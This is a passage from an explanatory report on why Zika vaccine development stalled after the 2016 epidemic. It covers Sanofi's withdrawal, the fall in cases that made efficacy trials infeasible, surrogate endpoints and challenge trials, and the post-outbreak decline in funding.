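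Two weeks later, on September 1, Sanofi announced that it would not continue developing the vaccine or seek a license for it from the Army, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi Quietly Ends Its Zika Vaccine Project* (2017).

### The dispute over price and the license

While Sanofi was developing the vaccine, it was negotiating for the exclusive right to sell it. On December 9, 2016, the Army published its intention to grant that right. The nonprofit group Knowledge Ecology International objected because the proposed license did not limit the price. Taxpayers had paid for the invention and were now paying to develop it, so the group wanted a guarantee that taxpayers could afford the product. Doctors Without Borders filed its own objection in January (Brennan, 2017, *Doctors Without Borders Objects to Sanofi Receiving an Exclusive License*).

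Politicians then took up the issue. In May 2017, Louisiana's governor asked the Army to add a reasonable-pricing provision, according to Knowledge Ecology International's timeline of the dispute. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would require federal agencies to secure fair prices whenever they licensed their inventions. The Army answered that it could not enforce future prices, and that an exclusive license was often the only way to attract a capable manufacturer.

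Sanofi argued that it was too early to discuss the price of a vaccine that might never exist. Heinrichs told Devex that there was "no clear path to commercialization" while the course of the disease remained so uncertain. The proposed license would also have required Sanofi to pay the government royalties. In a letter to a House subcommittee on May 22, a Sanofi executive wrote that the company was not pursuing the project for commercial return. It would set a price to "facilitate access," according to KFF's *Sanofi Will Price U.S. Army-Developed Zika Vaccine To ‘Facilitate Access,’ Executive Says*.

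Neither side could test its argument, because BARDA cut the contract three months after the letter and Sanofi stopped pursuing the license before receiving it.

### Which cause mattered most?

Heinrichs gave Loftus two reasons for Sanofi's exit: "change in epidemiology and lack of additional funding." With fewer infections, Sanofi expected to need several more years to develop the vaccine. The longer program would cost more, and BARDA could not commit the extra money.

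Besides the decline in cases, the schedule grew longer because Sanofi had to evaluate new doses that it had manufactured itself, and its statement also cited the results of phase 1. The company did not explain what was wrong with those results, but later publications suggest the problem was that the antibodies did not last. In the Army vaccine's first trials, more than 90 percent of participants had neutralizing antibodies about four weeks after their second dose. But in a trial that compared dosing schedules, average levels fell below a titer of 100 by week 16, and by week 28 only one of the eight people on the standard schedule and nobody on the other two still tested positive.

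In several animal studies, a titer of about 100 was needed to keep Zika out of the blood. A vaccine whose effect fades within months may still be useful in an outbreak, but it is poorly suited to protecting women before they become pregnant. The developers probably needed a higher dose or a later booster, and the Army and NIAID went on to test both. Sanofi may not have had all these results in August 2017, but even some of them would have meant that the vaccine needed more work, whether or not Zika had declined.

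The immediate cause was BARDA's decision to narrow its Zika program. Its director, Rick Bright, told CIDRAP that projects change for "technical, business, and epidemiological factors," but did not describe how these applied to Sanofi. The agency kept funding three other vaccines, from Takeda, Moderna and Brazil's Butantan Institute. Takeda's was very similar to the Army's, with the same inactivated strain of Zika virus and the same aluminum ingredient, so BARDA may have seen Sanofi's program as the easiest to drop. Takeda's contract was worth up to $312 million, according to Fierce Pharma, while Sanofi could have received $174 million.

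The license dispute probably mattered less than the fall in cases or the funding. Sanofi defended the deal for months and still did in May 2017, and BARDA acted before the company withdrew. But the dispute may have made it easier for Sanofi to leave. The company could have paid for further work itself, and nine months of criticism gave it another reason not to. Heinrichs complained of "negative publicity and political pressures" and called the company disheartened.

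### Did the program reach its restart point?

It is unclear whether Sanofi finished the work BARDA had offered to fund. Sanofi's statement describes the restart point as a goal. The company's decision not to seek a license would have complicated any restart, because the Army kept the patents and the original vaccine while Sanofi had the experience of manufacturing it on a larger scale. Vical's SARS program had been simpler to resume, at least in theory, because one company held almost everything.

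Research on the Army's vaccine continued after the partnership with Sanofi ended. Castanha and Marques list four phase 1 trials. Three were complete by 2020, and the fourth, in a region where related viruses circulate, was still under way. *Placental immunopathology and congenital transmission of Zika virus and Trypanosoma cruzi* cites a 2024 study in which the vaccine prevented infection of the placenta and fetus in animals, the kind of protection a Zika vaccine most needs to give. Yet the review still places the vaccine at phase 1, the stage it had reached when Sanofi took it on.

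### The vaccines that BARDA kept

Takeda, a Japanese company, had not yet tested its vaccine in people when BARDA cut Sanofi's contract. Fierce Pharma's *Takeda pushes U.S.-backed Zika vaccine into the clinic* reported that Takeda's phase 1 trial opened soon afterwards. The trial eventually included 271 adults, about half of whom had prior exposure to other flaviviruses. This matters because most people who need a Zika vaccine live where dengue, also a flavivirus, is common. The vaccine produced antibody levels comparable to those of people recovering from Zika, and Takeda chose the highest of three doses for phase 2.

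Takeda planned to enroll about 78 people in the phase 2 trial at five sites in the United States, starting on January 2, 2024, according to the registry entry *A Randomized, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled, Phase 2 Trial*. Takeda withdrew the trial before anyone joined. Another copy of the entry, *A Study of Purified Inactivated Zika Virus Vaccine (PIZV) in Healthy Adults*, confirms that the trial had no participants and gives no reason for the withdrawal.

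*Placental immunopathology and congenital transmission of Zika virus and Trypanosoma cruzi* cites the withdrawal as an example of how falling Zika cases complicated development. If so, the effect was indirect, because the trial would have measured side effects and antibodies in healthy Americans and did not need anyone to catch Zika. Takeda planned to exclude people who had recently traveled to countries with the disease. The company probably saw little chance of a later phase 3 trial or a market, and decided that even a 78-person trial was not worth paying for.

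Moderna's program shows what continued funding could buy. Its first Zika vaccine, mRNA-1325, produced very weak responses in people. Its second, mRNA-1893, encoded the same viral proteins but used a different signal sequence, the short stretch that directs a new protein through the cell. *mRNA lipid nanoparticle vaccines*, a recent review, gives an average antibody titer of 10 for the first vaccine at 10 micrograms and 454 for the second at 100 micrograms. The difference in dose exaggerates the improvement in design. But the second vaccine also produced about 20 times as many neutralizing antibodies as the first in animals, and the response in people lasted 13 months.

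BARDA and Moderna continued after Sanofi stopped in 2017. Moderna's second vaccine entered its first human trial and then a phase 2 trial with 809 participants in the United States and Puerto Rico. Had they stopped too, Moderna's best candidate would have been its first, which barely worked. The phase 2 trial compared two injections at either of two doses with a single injection at the higher dose, and with a placebo. It was not designed to show whether the vaccine prevents Zika. *A Systematic Review of Clinical Trials Using mRNA Vaccines for Infectious Diseases* reported that the trial's results were not yet available.

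The third vaccine that BARDA kept was Butantan's. Castanha and Marques, writing three years after Bright named it among the agency's projects, list no human trial of it. Butantan was running a phase 3 trial of a dengue vaccine in those years and may have put its effort there. Of the three vaccines BARDA continued to support, one went into a phase 2 trial, another had its phase 2 trial withdrawn, and the third had no recorded human trial by 2020.

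### Janssen and Valneva

Janssen, the vaccine division of Johnson & Johnson, built its candidate from a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. One injection fully protected monkeys and several kinds of laboratory mice. A single-dose vaccine would help in an outbreak, when people need protection quickly and may not return for a second dose. Janssen had completed a phase 1 trial by September 2020. At NIAID's 2023 workshop, developers gave updates on three of the most advanced candidates, and Janssen's was not among them. It is unclear whether the company cancelled the vaccine or only stopped spending on it.

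The French company Valneva made a Zika candidate, VLA1601, using the same production process as IXIARO, its licensed vaccine against Japanese encephalitis. Valneva and the American company Emergent BioSolutions reported good phase 1 results in 2018, but the next trial did not open until March 2024. In the meantime, Valneva had adapted its process to make a COVID-19 vaccine, and it used the improved process for a second version of the Zika candidate.

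Valneva (2025) announced the results on November 4. About 150 American adults had received two injections, four weeks apart, at a low, medium or high dose. Two further groups received the low dose with an additional adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. These two groups had the strongest responses. More than 93 percent of their members developed antibodies and average antibody levels rose more than 56-fold, compared with 86 percent and just over 7-fold in the 2018 trial. The company compared two separate trials, so differences in the participants or laboratory tests may explain some of the gap. There were no safety concerns.

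In the same announcement, Valneva said it would consider further development only if major private and public funding became available. It cited uncertainty about the market and about how regulators could approve a Zika vaccine. In May 2026, Valneva's product page still listed no further steps after these results.

Valneva did not describe this as a cancellation, and its Zika vaccine is better placed than most to resume development. The company sells IXIARO, so it has a commercial reason to keep its factory, staff and production process in use even if nobody funds Zika work, which helps explain how it could return to the vaccine after six years. Keeping them in use does not pay for phase 2, however, and the Zika vaccine's strong results were evidently not enough to attract that funding in advance.

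### Programs that faded

Some candidates had scientific problems that would have made them hard to continue anyway. NIAID's live vaccine was safe, but it produced antibodies in only a modest share of people, probably because its designers had weakened the virus too much. The DNA vaccine from Inovio and GeneOne produced low levels of neutralizing antibodies in about 60 percent of volunteers.

Researchers also worried that a Zika vaccine might make dengue worse. The viruses are so similar that antibodies against one can bind to the other without stopping it, which can help the second virus enter cells. Woodson and Morabito report that people who have had Zika may face a higher risk of severe dengue later, depending on which of the four dengue types they catch. Participants in the 2023 workshop concluded that developers should study this risk while continuing work on the vaccines. This concern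 may have made companies more cautious, but neither Sanofi nor Valneva gave it as a reason for stopping.

The workshop participants said development of most candidates had "stalled," and they blamed low incidence and a lack of resources. "Stalled" fits the record better than "abandoned." Sanofi's live vaccine was the clearest case of a company choosing to drop a candidate. BARDA planned a proper pause for the Army's vaccine, and the trial of NIAID's DNA vaccine completed its injections but produced no efficacy result. Takeda, Janssen and Valneva each finished a successful or promising early stage and then did not pay for the next one. The companies made these decisions years apart, between about 2018 and 2025, and each decision could look reasonable to the company that made it.

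Because the programs declined slowly, developers kept learning for years after the emergency, and by 2025 Moderna and Valneva both had better vaccines than those they made during the outbreak. But a program that declines slowly may never get the orderly shutdown that BARDA offered Sanofi.

The remaining vaccines would also be slow to help in a new outbreak. Woodson and Morabito warn that developers had made only limited quantities and could not quickly supply large populations. In 2023, seven years after the emergency, the workshop participants still had as a goal an approved phase 3 plan and enough vaccine ready in the places where Zika was likely to return, so that a trial could begin as soon as cases rose.

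## Why could the vaccines not be tested once infections fell?

How much an efficacy trial can show depends more on the number of cases than on the number of participants. People who never encounter the virus add almost nothing to the comparison between the vaccine and placebo groups, because they would have stayed healthy either way. A trial of 2,000 people with 40 cases measures efficacy much more precisely than a trial of 20,000 people with four.

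Human trials of SARS vaccines began only after the last known case, so there were no infections left to show whether the vaccines worked. Zika never disappeared, but it became so rare that researchers could recruit thousands of volunteers and still have almost no cases to compare. This obstacle was separate from the loss of funding, and more money could have removed only part of it.

### How many cases does a trial need?

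Statisticians often estimate the number with the Schoenfeld formula. For a trial that assigns equal numbers of people to vaccine and placebo, it is:

cases needed = 4 × (a + b)² ÷ (ln R)²

R is the risk of disease in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the placebo group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value of a depends on the risk of a false positive that the researchers accept, and b depends on the risk they accept of missing a real effect.

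Suppose a vaccine prevents 60 percent of cases, so that R is 0.4. The researchers want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and they use a two-sided test with the conventional 5 percent false-positive rate. Then a is 1.96, b is 0.84 and ln R is −0.92. The formula gives 37.4, so the trial needs 38 cases, about 27 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group.

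The formula does not include the number of participants, which matters only because a larger group usually produces more cases. With 2,338 participants, the size of the main Zika efficacy trial, 38 cases will occur if about 2.3 percent of the placebo group falls ill. At one-tenth of that rate, the trial needs about 23,400 people to reach 38 cases. The table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker vaccines. These figures are based on the example's assumptions, not the trial's protocol.

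| True efficacy | Cases needed | Participants if 2.3% of the placebo group falls ill | Participants if 0.23% falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 930 | 9,300 |
| 60% | 38 | 2,340 | 23,400 |
| 40% | 121 | 6,500 | 65,000 |

A real trial would need more people than this, because some participants drop out and others are already immune. Researchers in the example also have to show only that the vaccine works better than nothing. To show that a vaccine with 60 percent efficacy prevents at least 30 percent of cases, they would need about 100 cases.

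### How quickly did the cases disappear?

Vannice and colleagues describe a fall in reported Zika cases from over 132,000 in February 2016 to 2,550 in July 2018. This is a 52-fold drop in 29 months, so cases halved about every five months on average. The decline was faster at first, with much of it coming during 2016.

A steady decline in infections limits what a longer trial can achieve. If cases keep halving every five months, a group of participants will only ever have about as many infections as they would in seven months at the starting rate. A two-year trial would capture nearly all of them, and extending it to ten years would add very little. Starting earlier helps much more, because each five-month delay halves the total.

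A trial of Sanofi's dengue vaccine was already running in Latin America when Zika arrived, so its researchers could test the blood samples they were collecting for Zika. *Zika and Dengue Interactions in the Context of a Large Dengue Vaccine* reports that they found the virus in 237 participants, all during periods that overlapped the peak of the epidemic. That is six times the 38 cases in the example, but the dengue trial had about 20,000 participants. At the same rate, a trial the size of NIAID's would have had about 19 cases with a 60 percent effective vaccine, which is still too few. The true rate was probably higher, because the dengue researchers were looking for people with fever and many people with Zika have none.

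A trial's location mattered as well as its timing. In Mexico, 6 percent of samples tested positive for Zika, but in Brazil, which had an enormous epidemic, only two of 1,017 did. A Zika vaccine trial at those Brazilian sites could have failed even in a peak year.

### NIAID's efficacy trial

NIAID ran the only Zika trial designed to measure protection, VRC 705, which tested a DNA vaccine from the institute's Vaccine Research Center. Vaccinations began on March 29, 2017, 13 months after the February 2016 peak. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, still called Zika "a pandemic in progress" in NIH's *Phase 2 Zika vaccine trial begins in U.S., Central and South America* (2017).

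In part A of the trial, 90 adults received the vaccine at different doses and with different numbers of injections, to help choose a schedule. Part B tested efficacy. Researchers randomly assigned 2,338 people aged 15 to 35, one to one, to three doses of vaccine or salt water, given four weeks apart with a needle-free device. Neither the participants nor the researchers examining them knew who had received which. The researchers planned to follow each person for 96 weeks.

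Anyone with a possible symptom of Zika gave blood and urine for a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. The researchers also tested stored blood for infections without symptoms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *VRC 705*. This was a sensible way to find more cases, but PCR can detect the virus in blood only for a limited time, so it could miss an infection that occurred between two visits.

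NIAID also expanded the trial from the 11 sites it announced in 2017 to 17, adding Colombia and Ecuador to its original list of countries. More sites gave the researchers a better chance of being in the right place if Zika flared up. They had to advise participants on how to avoid infection, which probably reduced the number of cases further.

Doubts about the trial appeared early. In January 2018 Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told a meeting it was "unclear if efficacy endpoint can be met" (Durbin (2018)). Two months later, the experts at the WHO and NIH meeting still thought the trial might show whether the vaccine worked.

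The trial finished on October 4, 2019, with too few infections to measure protection. NIAID posted results to the US trial registry in December 2020, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva and two other sites that reproduce the entry don't give the number of confirmed cases in each group or any conclusion from NIAID about efficacy. According to a version of the entry last updated in January 2023 and reproduced in trials.co's *VRC 705*, tens of thousands of stored samples were still awaiting tests that NIAID had expected to finish in 2022. A year later, Syfrah's *NCT03110770* listed only background papers, none of which reported the trial's efficacy result.

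With only a handful of infections, a trial can easily produce the same numbers for a very good vaccine and a useless one, so the missing result is not evidence against the vaccine.

### How rare had Zika become?

After BARDA cut Sanofi's vaccine contract, it kept funding a study that directly measured how little Zika there was. Sanofi followed 2,400 people aged 15 to 40 for a year each, between April 2017 and December 2018, without giving any of them a vaccine.

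During that time, 681 people in Sanofi's *Prospective Surveillance and Case Definition Study of Zika Virus Disease and Infection* had symptoms that might have been Zika, but only three had confirmed cases. The stricter analysis excluded one of those three. Three cases among 2,400 people is a rate of about 0.125 percent a year, or 0.23 percent over the 96 weeks that NIAID planned to follow its participants.

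This is almost exactly the lower rate in the sample-size example. If NIAID's participants had faced the same risk as Sanofi's, and the vaccine had been 60 percent effective, the trial would have had about four cases. Reaching 38 cases would have taken about 23,500 people. Because the estimate is based on only three cases, the true rate could easily have been two or three times higher or several times lower. Even at three times the rate, a trial would have needed nearly 8,000 people.

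Many of the people in Sanofi's study were probably immune. Blood tests at the start found Zika antibodies in 52.6 percent of them, and in about 80 percent at one Mexican site. The places with the largest epidemics therefore had the fewest susceptible people for a trial. NIAID excluded volunteers who reported a confirmed Zika infection, but people who had caught the virus without noticing could still join.

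Researchers could have needed fewer participants by screening out people with antibodies and counting infections as well as illnesses. In Sanofi's study, 917 people had no sign of past infection on either of two antibody tests, and five of them became infected during the year, about 0.5 percent. At that rate, the trial in the example would need about 10,000 participants for a year. That is far fewer, but still four times the size of NIAID's trial, and the researchers would have had to screen about 26,000 people to find enough who were susceptible.

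False positives also do more damage when infections are rare. Sanofi's researchers recorded 1,760 suspected episodes of Zika. If the PCR test had given a false positive once in every 500 episodes, there would have been three or four false cases, about as many as the real ones. In a vaccine trial, false cases occur equally often in both groups, so they make a good vaccine look weaker than it is.

A company willing to spend enough could have run a trial with 25,000 people, but it would have been a poor investment because cases were still falling and the number of participants needed would have kept rising. Researchers could instead have prepared sites and waited for the next outbreak, but Vannice and colleagues note that some local Zika epidemics in Latin America lasted only a few months. Part of that time would have passed before participants finished their injections. Researchers testing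 Ebola vaccines also had to try to get results before an outbreak ended.

### Could other evidence replace an efficacy trial?

When WHO and NIH held a meeting in March 2018, field trials already looked close to impossible. Experts there discussed other evidence that might support approval: antibody levels in vaccinated people, animal experiments, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

Regulators had legal routes for using such evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. It can also use the animal rule, which accepts animal studies in place of human efficacy trials when those are not feasible. The European Medicines Agency can grant a conditional authorization or approve a product under exceptional circumstances. These routes generally require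 the developer to confirm the benefit after approval.

For Zika, the hardest question was whether a vaccine would protect a fetus, and even a successful efficacy trial would not have answered it. VRC 705 counted infections in adults and excluded women who were pregnant or planning to become pregnant in the months after vaccination. A trial that counted affected babies directly would need about 16,400 pregnant women at the higher infection rate in the example and about 164,000 at the lower rate, assuming the US estimate that about one in seven babies of infected mothers is affected.

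Protecting a fetus may also require a vaccine that does more than prevent symptoms in the mother. Women with no symptoms, and presumably little virus in their blood, have had babies with serious birth defects. The vaccine may therefore need to provide sterilizing immunity, which stops the virus from establishing an infection.

### Antibody levels as a surrogate

Vaccines against related viruses gave good reason to think antibodies could serve as a surrogate endpoint for Zika. Regulators already accept a neutralizing antibody titer of 10 as a sign of protection for Japanese encephalitis and tick-borne encephalitis vaccines. For yellow fever, researchers have proposed a titer as low as 5.

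For Zika, the antibody titer of about 100 that protected vaccinated animals also seems to be protective when the antibodies are human. Researchers injected mice with blood serum from people in early vaccine trials, then exposed the mice to Zika. Serum with a similar titer protected them. This method, called passive transfer, provides strong evidence that human antibodies can block the virus, because the mice received nothing else from the vaccine. In other studies, vaccinated mice remained protected after researchers removed their T cells, which also suggests that antibodies provided most of the protection.

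Choosing one antibody level that marks protection for every vaccine is difficult. In unpublished NIH results, two closely related DNA vaccines produced similar antibody titers in animals but different levels of protection, so something about the antibodies besides their quantity must have mattered. In large dengue vaccine trials, people with more antibodies were less likely to fall ill, but researchers never found a level that reliably marked protection.

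Laboratories also measure neutralizing antibodies in different ways, so the same blood can produce different titers. Durbin's slides give average titers of 48, 150 and 304 for three phase 1 groups that received the DNA vaccine NIAID later used in VRC 705. Two of those are above the threshold of 100, but that means little unless the same test produced both the titers and the threshold. WHO adopted a reference sample in October 2018 so that laboratories could put their results on a common scale.

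No one knows whether the antibody level that protects an adult from illness also protects a fetus. An antibody threshold could support the approval of a vaccine against Zika disease in adults, and it would be reasonable to hope that the vaccine also protects during pregnancy.

### Evidence from animals

Of these substitutes, only animal experiments can examine a fetus directly. Researchers can vaccinate a female, infect her during pregnancy, and look for the virus in the placenta and the young. They found much less Zika genetic material in vaccinated mice and in their placentas and fetuses, and the vaccines prevented placental damage and fetal death.

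Researchers also tested NIAID's DNA vaccine in monkeys, whose pregnancies are more like those of humans. They vaccinated female macaques, mated them and infected them during pregnancy. The vaccine prevented the virus from persisting in the mothers' blood and improved the outcome for the fetuses, according to *Improved DNA Vaccine Delivery with Needle-Free Injection Systems*.

The US Army's vaccine has similar evidence, but *Placental immunopathology and congenital transmission of Zika virus and Trypanosoma cruzi* lists no reports of fetal protection for Takeda's or Valneva's. Those two vaccines may protect a fetus just as well. Experiments to test this are probably worth funding while the programs are paused, since they need no outbreak and address the main reason for having the vaccine.

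A good result in macaques still leaves uncertainty about the human placenta and about how long protection lasts. Vannice and colleagues point out that a vaccine may block infection completely four weeks after the last dose but not a year later. A woman might become pregnant several years after vaccination, so an experiment that exposes animals to the virus soon after vaccination can make a vaccine look better than it would be in use.

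### Deliberately infecting volunteers

A human challenge trial avoids the shortage of cases by deliberately exposing volunteers to the pathogen. If 90 percent of unvaccinated volunteers become infected after exposure, a trial could detect 60 percent efficacy with roughly 25 to 30 people, about a thousandth of the number a field trial would have needed at Sanofi's rate. The FDA had recently set a precedent by licensing a cholera vaccine using efficacy results from a challenge trial.

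In December 2016, NIAID and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research asked a group of experts whether Zika challenge trials could be ethical. The experts advised against them for the time being. Volunteers might pass the virus to people who had not agreed to take part, including sexual partners and, through them, fetuses, and nobody knew how long volunteers would remain infectious. The experts also thought Zika was still common enough for ordinary efficacy trials, so the benefit of a challenge trial did not justify the risk.

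The concern about other people was well founded, but the forecast about field trials was wrong. It was already doubtful when the experts made it, because WHO had ended the Zika emergency the month before and NIAID had yet to vaccinate anyone in its efficacy trial. The experts could have recommended preparing the virus strains and safety rules in case the field trials failed, which would have exposed nobody to Zika.

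By March 2018 the case for challenge trials was stronger, because field trials had become very difficult and new data suggested that people with little virus in their blood could transmit it for only about 30 days. Researchers could reduce the remaining risk by enrolling only women past childbearing age or by requiring highly effective contraception. Regulators from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed that challenge trials might be useful for evaluating Zika vaccines.

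A team at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health later ran a challenge study in the United States. It gave healthy men and non-pregnant women either a placebo or one of two Zika strains, then monitored them in an inpatient unit. According to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, the volunteers tolerated both strains well, and the most common symptoms were rash and joint pain. The team was still analyzing how long volunteers shed the virus and planned to study whether mosquitoes could pick it up from them.

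These results show that researchers can infect volunteers with Zika under controlled conditions without serious harm. The study tested only the method, so it does not show that a vaccine works. Researchers spent years getting this far, and a company deciding in 2018 whether to continue a Zika program could not count on a challenge trial being available.

A vaccine challenge trial could show how well a vaccine prevents infection in adults and what antibody level is associated with protection. Researchers could then look for that level in people ineligible for the trial. They could not infect pregnant women, so any conclusion about the fetus would be indirect. If vaccinated volunteers showed no sign of infection, protection in pregnancy would be quite likely, at least soon after vaccination. If the vaccine only reduced the amount of virus in their blood, protection in pregnancy would remain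 uncertain.

### Ixchiq and the surrogate route

Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, is a useful test of whether a surrogate endpoint can get an outbreak vaccine approved. Chikungunya causes fever and joint pain that can last for months, and *Aedes* mosquitoes spread it, as they do Zika. Valneva, which makes Ixchiq, also has the paused Zika candidate.

The FDA granted accelerated approval to Ixchiq, Valneva's chikungunya vaccine, in November 2023 without a trial that counted infections. To choose an antibody threshold, researchers had injected monkeys with antibodies from vaccinated people and then exposed them to chikungunya. Others had done much the same with Zika in mice. About 99 percent of the vaccinated people whose antibodies Valneva measured reached the threshold four weeks after a single dose. The FDA required the company to confirm later that the vaccine prevents disease.

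In August 2025, less than two years later, the FDA suspended the US license for Ixchiq. It cited serious illnesses resembling chikungunya in people who had received the vaccine, including a death from brain inflammation that it attributed to the vaccine. Ixchiq contains a weakened live virus, which can cause symptoms like those of the disease.

The suspension concerned safety, so it does not show that the antibody threshold was wrong. But approval without an efficacy trial probably left Ixchiq more vulnerable to suspension. Regulators must weigh a vaccine's harms against the disease it prevents, and the FDA noted that studies had not yet confirmed Ixchiq's clinical benefit. Safety evidence was also limited, because only about 3,500 people had received the vaccine in trials before approval, too few to give a good estimate of rare harms. An efficacy trial with tens of thousands of participants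 would also have produced much more safety data.

The leading Zika candidates carry less of this risk because they are inactivated, DNA and mRNA vaccines, which contain no virus that can multiply. They would still need studies after approval to confirm a benefit, and those studies require Zika cases. Vannice and colleagues warn that such studies would be difficult even in an outbreak. Researchers would need to vaccinate many people, record who was vaccinated and link each mother's record to her baby's. Most of the birth defects also occurred in parts of Brazil with limited surveillance. Vannice and colleagues recommend writing the protocols and obtaining ethical and regulatory approval in advance.

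A surrogate endpoint could therefore let a Zika vaccine be ready before the next outbreak, but the sponsor would have to go years without knowing whether it could ever complete the required studies. The FDA suspended Ixchiq about ten weeks before Valneva cited the unclear route to approval as a reason for not continuing its Zika vaccine without outside money.

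## Why did the money leave before the vaccines were ready, and was that reasonable?

Even if regulators could approve a vaccine based on antibody levels, someone would still need to pay for it between outbreaks. For SARS and Zika, much of the money disappeared within a few years. This is part of demand decay, the fall in money, attention and willingness to adopt a countermeasure after a crisis passes. Demand decay stopped some trials that could have run without an outbreak. Takeda's withdrawn Zika trial and Baylor's unfunded SARS trial would both have measured safety and antibodies in healthy volunteers.

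### How quickly did funding fall?

The funding record is clearest for Zika. Worldwide funding for all Zika research rose from $6 million in 2015 to $243 million in 2017 and was tailing off by 2018, according to *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020) by Policy Cures Research, a think tank that runs the yearly G-FINDER survey of spending on neglected and emerging diseases. Funding for Zika vaccines alone fell from about $163 million in 2017 to $43 million in 2019 and $23 million in 2023, according to *Challenges in outbreak vaccine development in the changing political climate* (Mbanya, Borri and colleagues, 2025). That is a drop of 74 percent in two years and 86 percent in six.

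The money also arrived late. Reported Zika cases in the Americas peaked in February 2016, but vaccine funding didn't peak until 2017, after WHO had ended the emergency.

Coronavirus funding has to be pieced together from several counts. NIAID raised its SARS funding from at most $5 million a year to $51 million in 2003, according to STAT News figures cited by Quartz. Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication* (2020) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent agency, funded 28 coronavirus grants in 2002 and 103 in 2008, after which the number fell steeply. *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kiszewski, Cleary et al., 2021) counted only money linked to published vaccine research. By that measure, coronavirus funding peaked in 2005, fell until 2013, peaked again in 2015 after the MERS outbreak, and then dropped quickly.

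Coronavirus research never lost all its funding. *Blind Spot*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted $685 million in NIH spending from 2003 to early 2020, or about $40 million a year. G-FINDER's worldwide figure for 2018 was $41 million. But this money had to cover basic research, drugs and vaccines, for MERS as well as SARS. Just before COVID-19, companies were involved in trials of only six coronavirus products, all in phase 1 and all with public support. Three of the six were vaccines, all for MERS.

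| What was counted | Before | Peak | Afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH coronavirus grants | 28 (2002) | 103 (2008) | Steep fall | Undark |
| All Zika research, worldwide | $6 million (2015) | $243 million (2017) | Lower in 2018 | Policy Cures Research |
| Zika vaccines, worldwide | No figure | $163 million (2017) | $43 million (2019), $23 million (2023) | Mbanya and colleagues |
| Ebola vaccines, worldwide | Under $50 million (2013) | Over $600 million (2015) | Down more than 40 percent | Mbanya and colleagues |

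Funding totals from different sources should not be combined, because the counting method can change them greatly. Kading, Cohnstaedt and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Arboviruses in the United States*, searched NIH's database for every project that mentioned West Nile virus, which mosquitoes also spread, and found $1.49 billion since 1985. *A 20-year historical review of West Nile virus since its initial emergence* used the same database and found about $67 million for 2000 to 2019. Most of the difference probably comes from large projects that mention West Nile among many other viruses. The direction of change within each count is more reliable than the amount.

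Kading and colleagues also looked at three mosquito-borne viruses that had been in the United States for decades. NIH funding for these was steadier than for Zika, but much smaller. Research on La Crosse encephalitis virus, for example, got $41 million over 35 years. Even steady funding at that level would not have been enough to finish a Zika vaccine.

### Emergency money and newer threats

The US Congress approved $1.1 billion for Zika in September 2016, seven months after WHO declared the emergency and two months before WHO ended it. This was an emergency appropriation, outside the regular budget. Such funding pays for a surge of work but does not continue the next year unless Congress votes for it again.

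Emergency money can run out while a disease is still causing harm, as happened with mosquito control in the United States. After West Nile virus reached the country in 1999, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid states to improve their surveillance and laboratories. It began reducing the payments in 2004. By 2013 many programs had cut back or lost what they had built, although West Nile was still causing large epidemics. The CDC then gave states $97 million for Zika. Kading and colleagues report that many programs reduced their capacity again as that money shrank too.

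Newer outbreaks also drew money and researchers away. After SARS, public health agencies turned to bird flu and later to Ebola and Zika. Policy Cures Research found that in 2018, as Zika funding was falling, a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo ended the decline in Ebola funding.

Funding for infectious disease research as a whole was also shrinking. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* (Head, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 94,074 research awards from public and charitable funders. Annual funding rose to $8.4 billion in 2006 and fell to $4.2 billion by 2017. Some of the loss in coronavirus research funding after 2008 was therefore part of a wider decline unrelated to SARS.

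The cuts hit small laboratories hardest. Brenda Hogue, a virologist at Arizona State University, started work on a SARS vaccine after the outbreak. She told Undark that when funding dropped in 2008, the vaccine "went into limbo" and her group turned to other work. Ralph Baric and Mark Denison, who had larger grants shared among several teams, kept their funding and later helped show that the antiviral drug remdesivir could be used against COVID-19. Susan Weiss of the University of Pennsylvania said the researchers who joined the field after SARS were as quick to leave as they had been to enter.

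### Why companies did not replace the public money

A company that responds to an outbreak has to take scientists and factory time away from its other products. An executive at the British drug company GSK said that its experience with SARS, pandemic flu and Ebola had been "very disruptive" and that it did not want outbreak work to compete with its own programs. Public Citizen, a group that opposes drug monopolies, quotes this as GSK's reason for cutting back its epidemic work. The group chose examples that support its case, but this explanation is GSK's own. A grant that covered only the direct cost of a trial would not have addressed GSK's objection, because the trial would still have disrupted its other programs.

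Factories are also hard to keep in reserve. Mbanya and colleagues report that AstraZeneca cancelled a £450 million expansion of its vaccine plant in Liverpool and blamed the British government's decision to reduce its funding for pandemic vaccines.

Uncertain sales would have been a problem even for a company with staff and factory space to spare. In 2012, Cassels, of NIAID, wrote that the economics of SARS vaccines were unfavorable, partly because demand was uncertain, but that SARS could return and a commercial vaccine was still needed. NIAID could therefore think a vaccine was worth having even though no company was likely to make one.

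Companies complained of the same problem after later outbreaks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a Johnson & Johnson executive said there was "no financial incentive" to develop a vaccine. Public Citizen replied that the company had $82 billion in annual revenue. Johnson & Johnson could afford the work, but so could most large drug companies, and only four of the 20 largest had major vaccine programs. Cancer drugs offered better returns, and in mid-2019 large companies were developing 195 new compounds for cancer, compared with 65 for infectious diseases and vaccines combined.

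Falling case numbers also raised the cost of trials. In September 2017 Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, told Loftus that the institute's Zika trial might need up to 5,000 volunteers if infections stayed low, compared with about 2,600 if they rose. He called vaccine development for such unpredictable diseases "a risky business." Sponsors had to pay more for a product that fewer people seemed to need. Sanofi left that month, after BARDA narrowed the company's contract.

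### Do people lose interest after other disasters?

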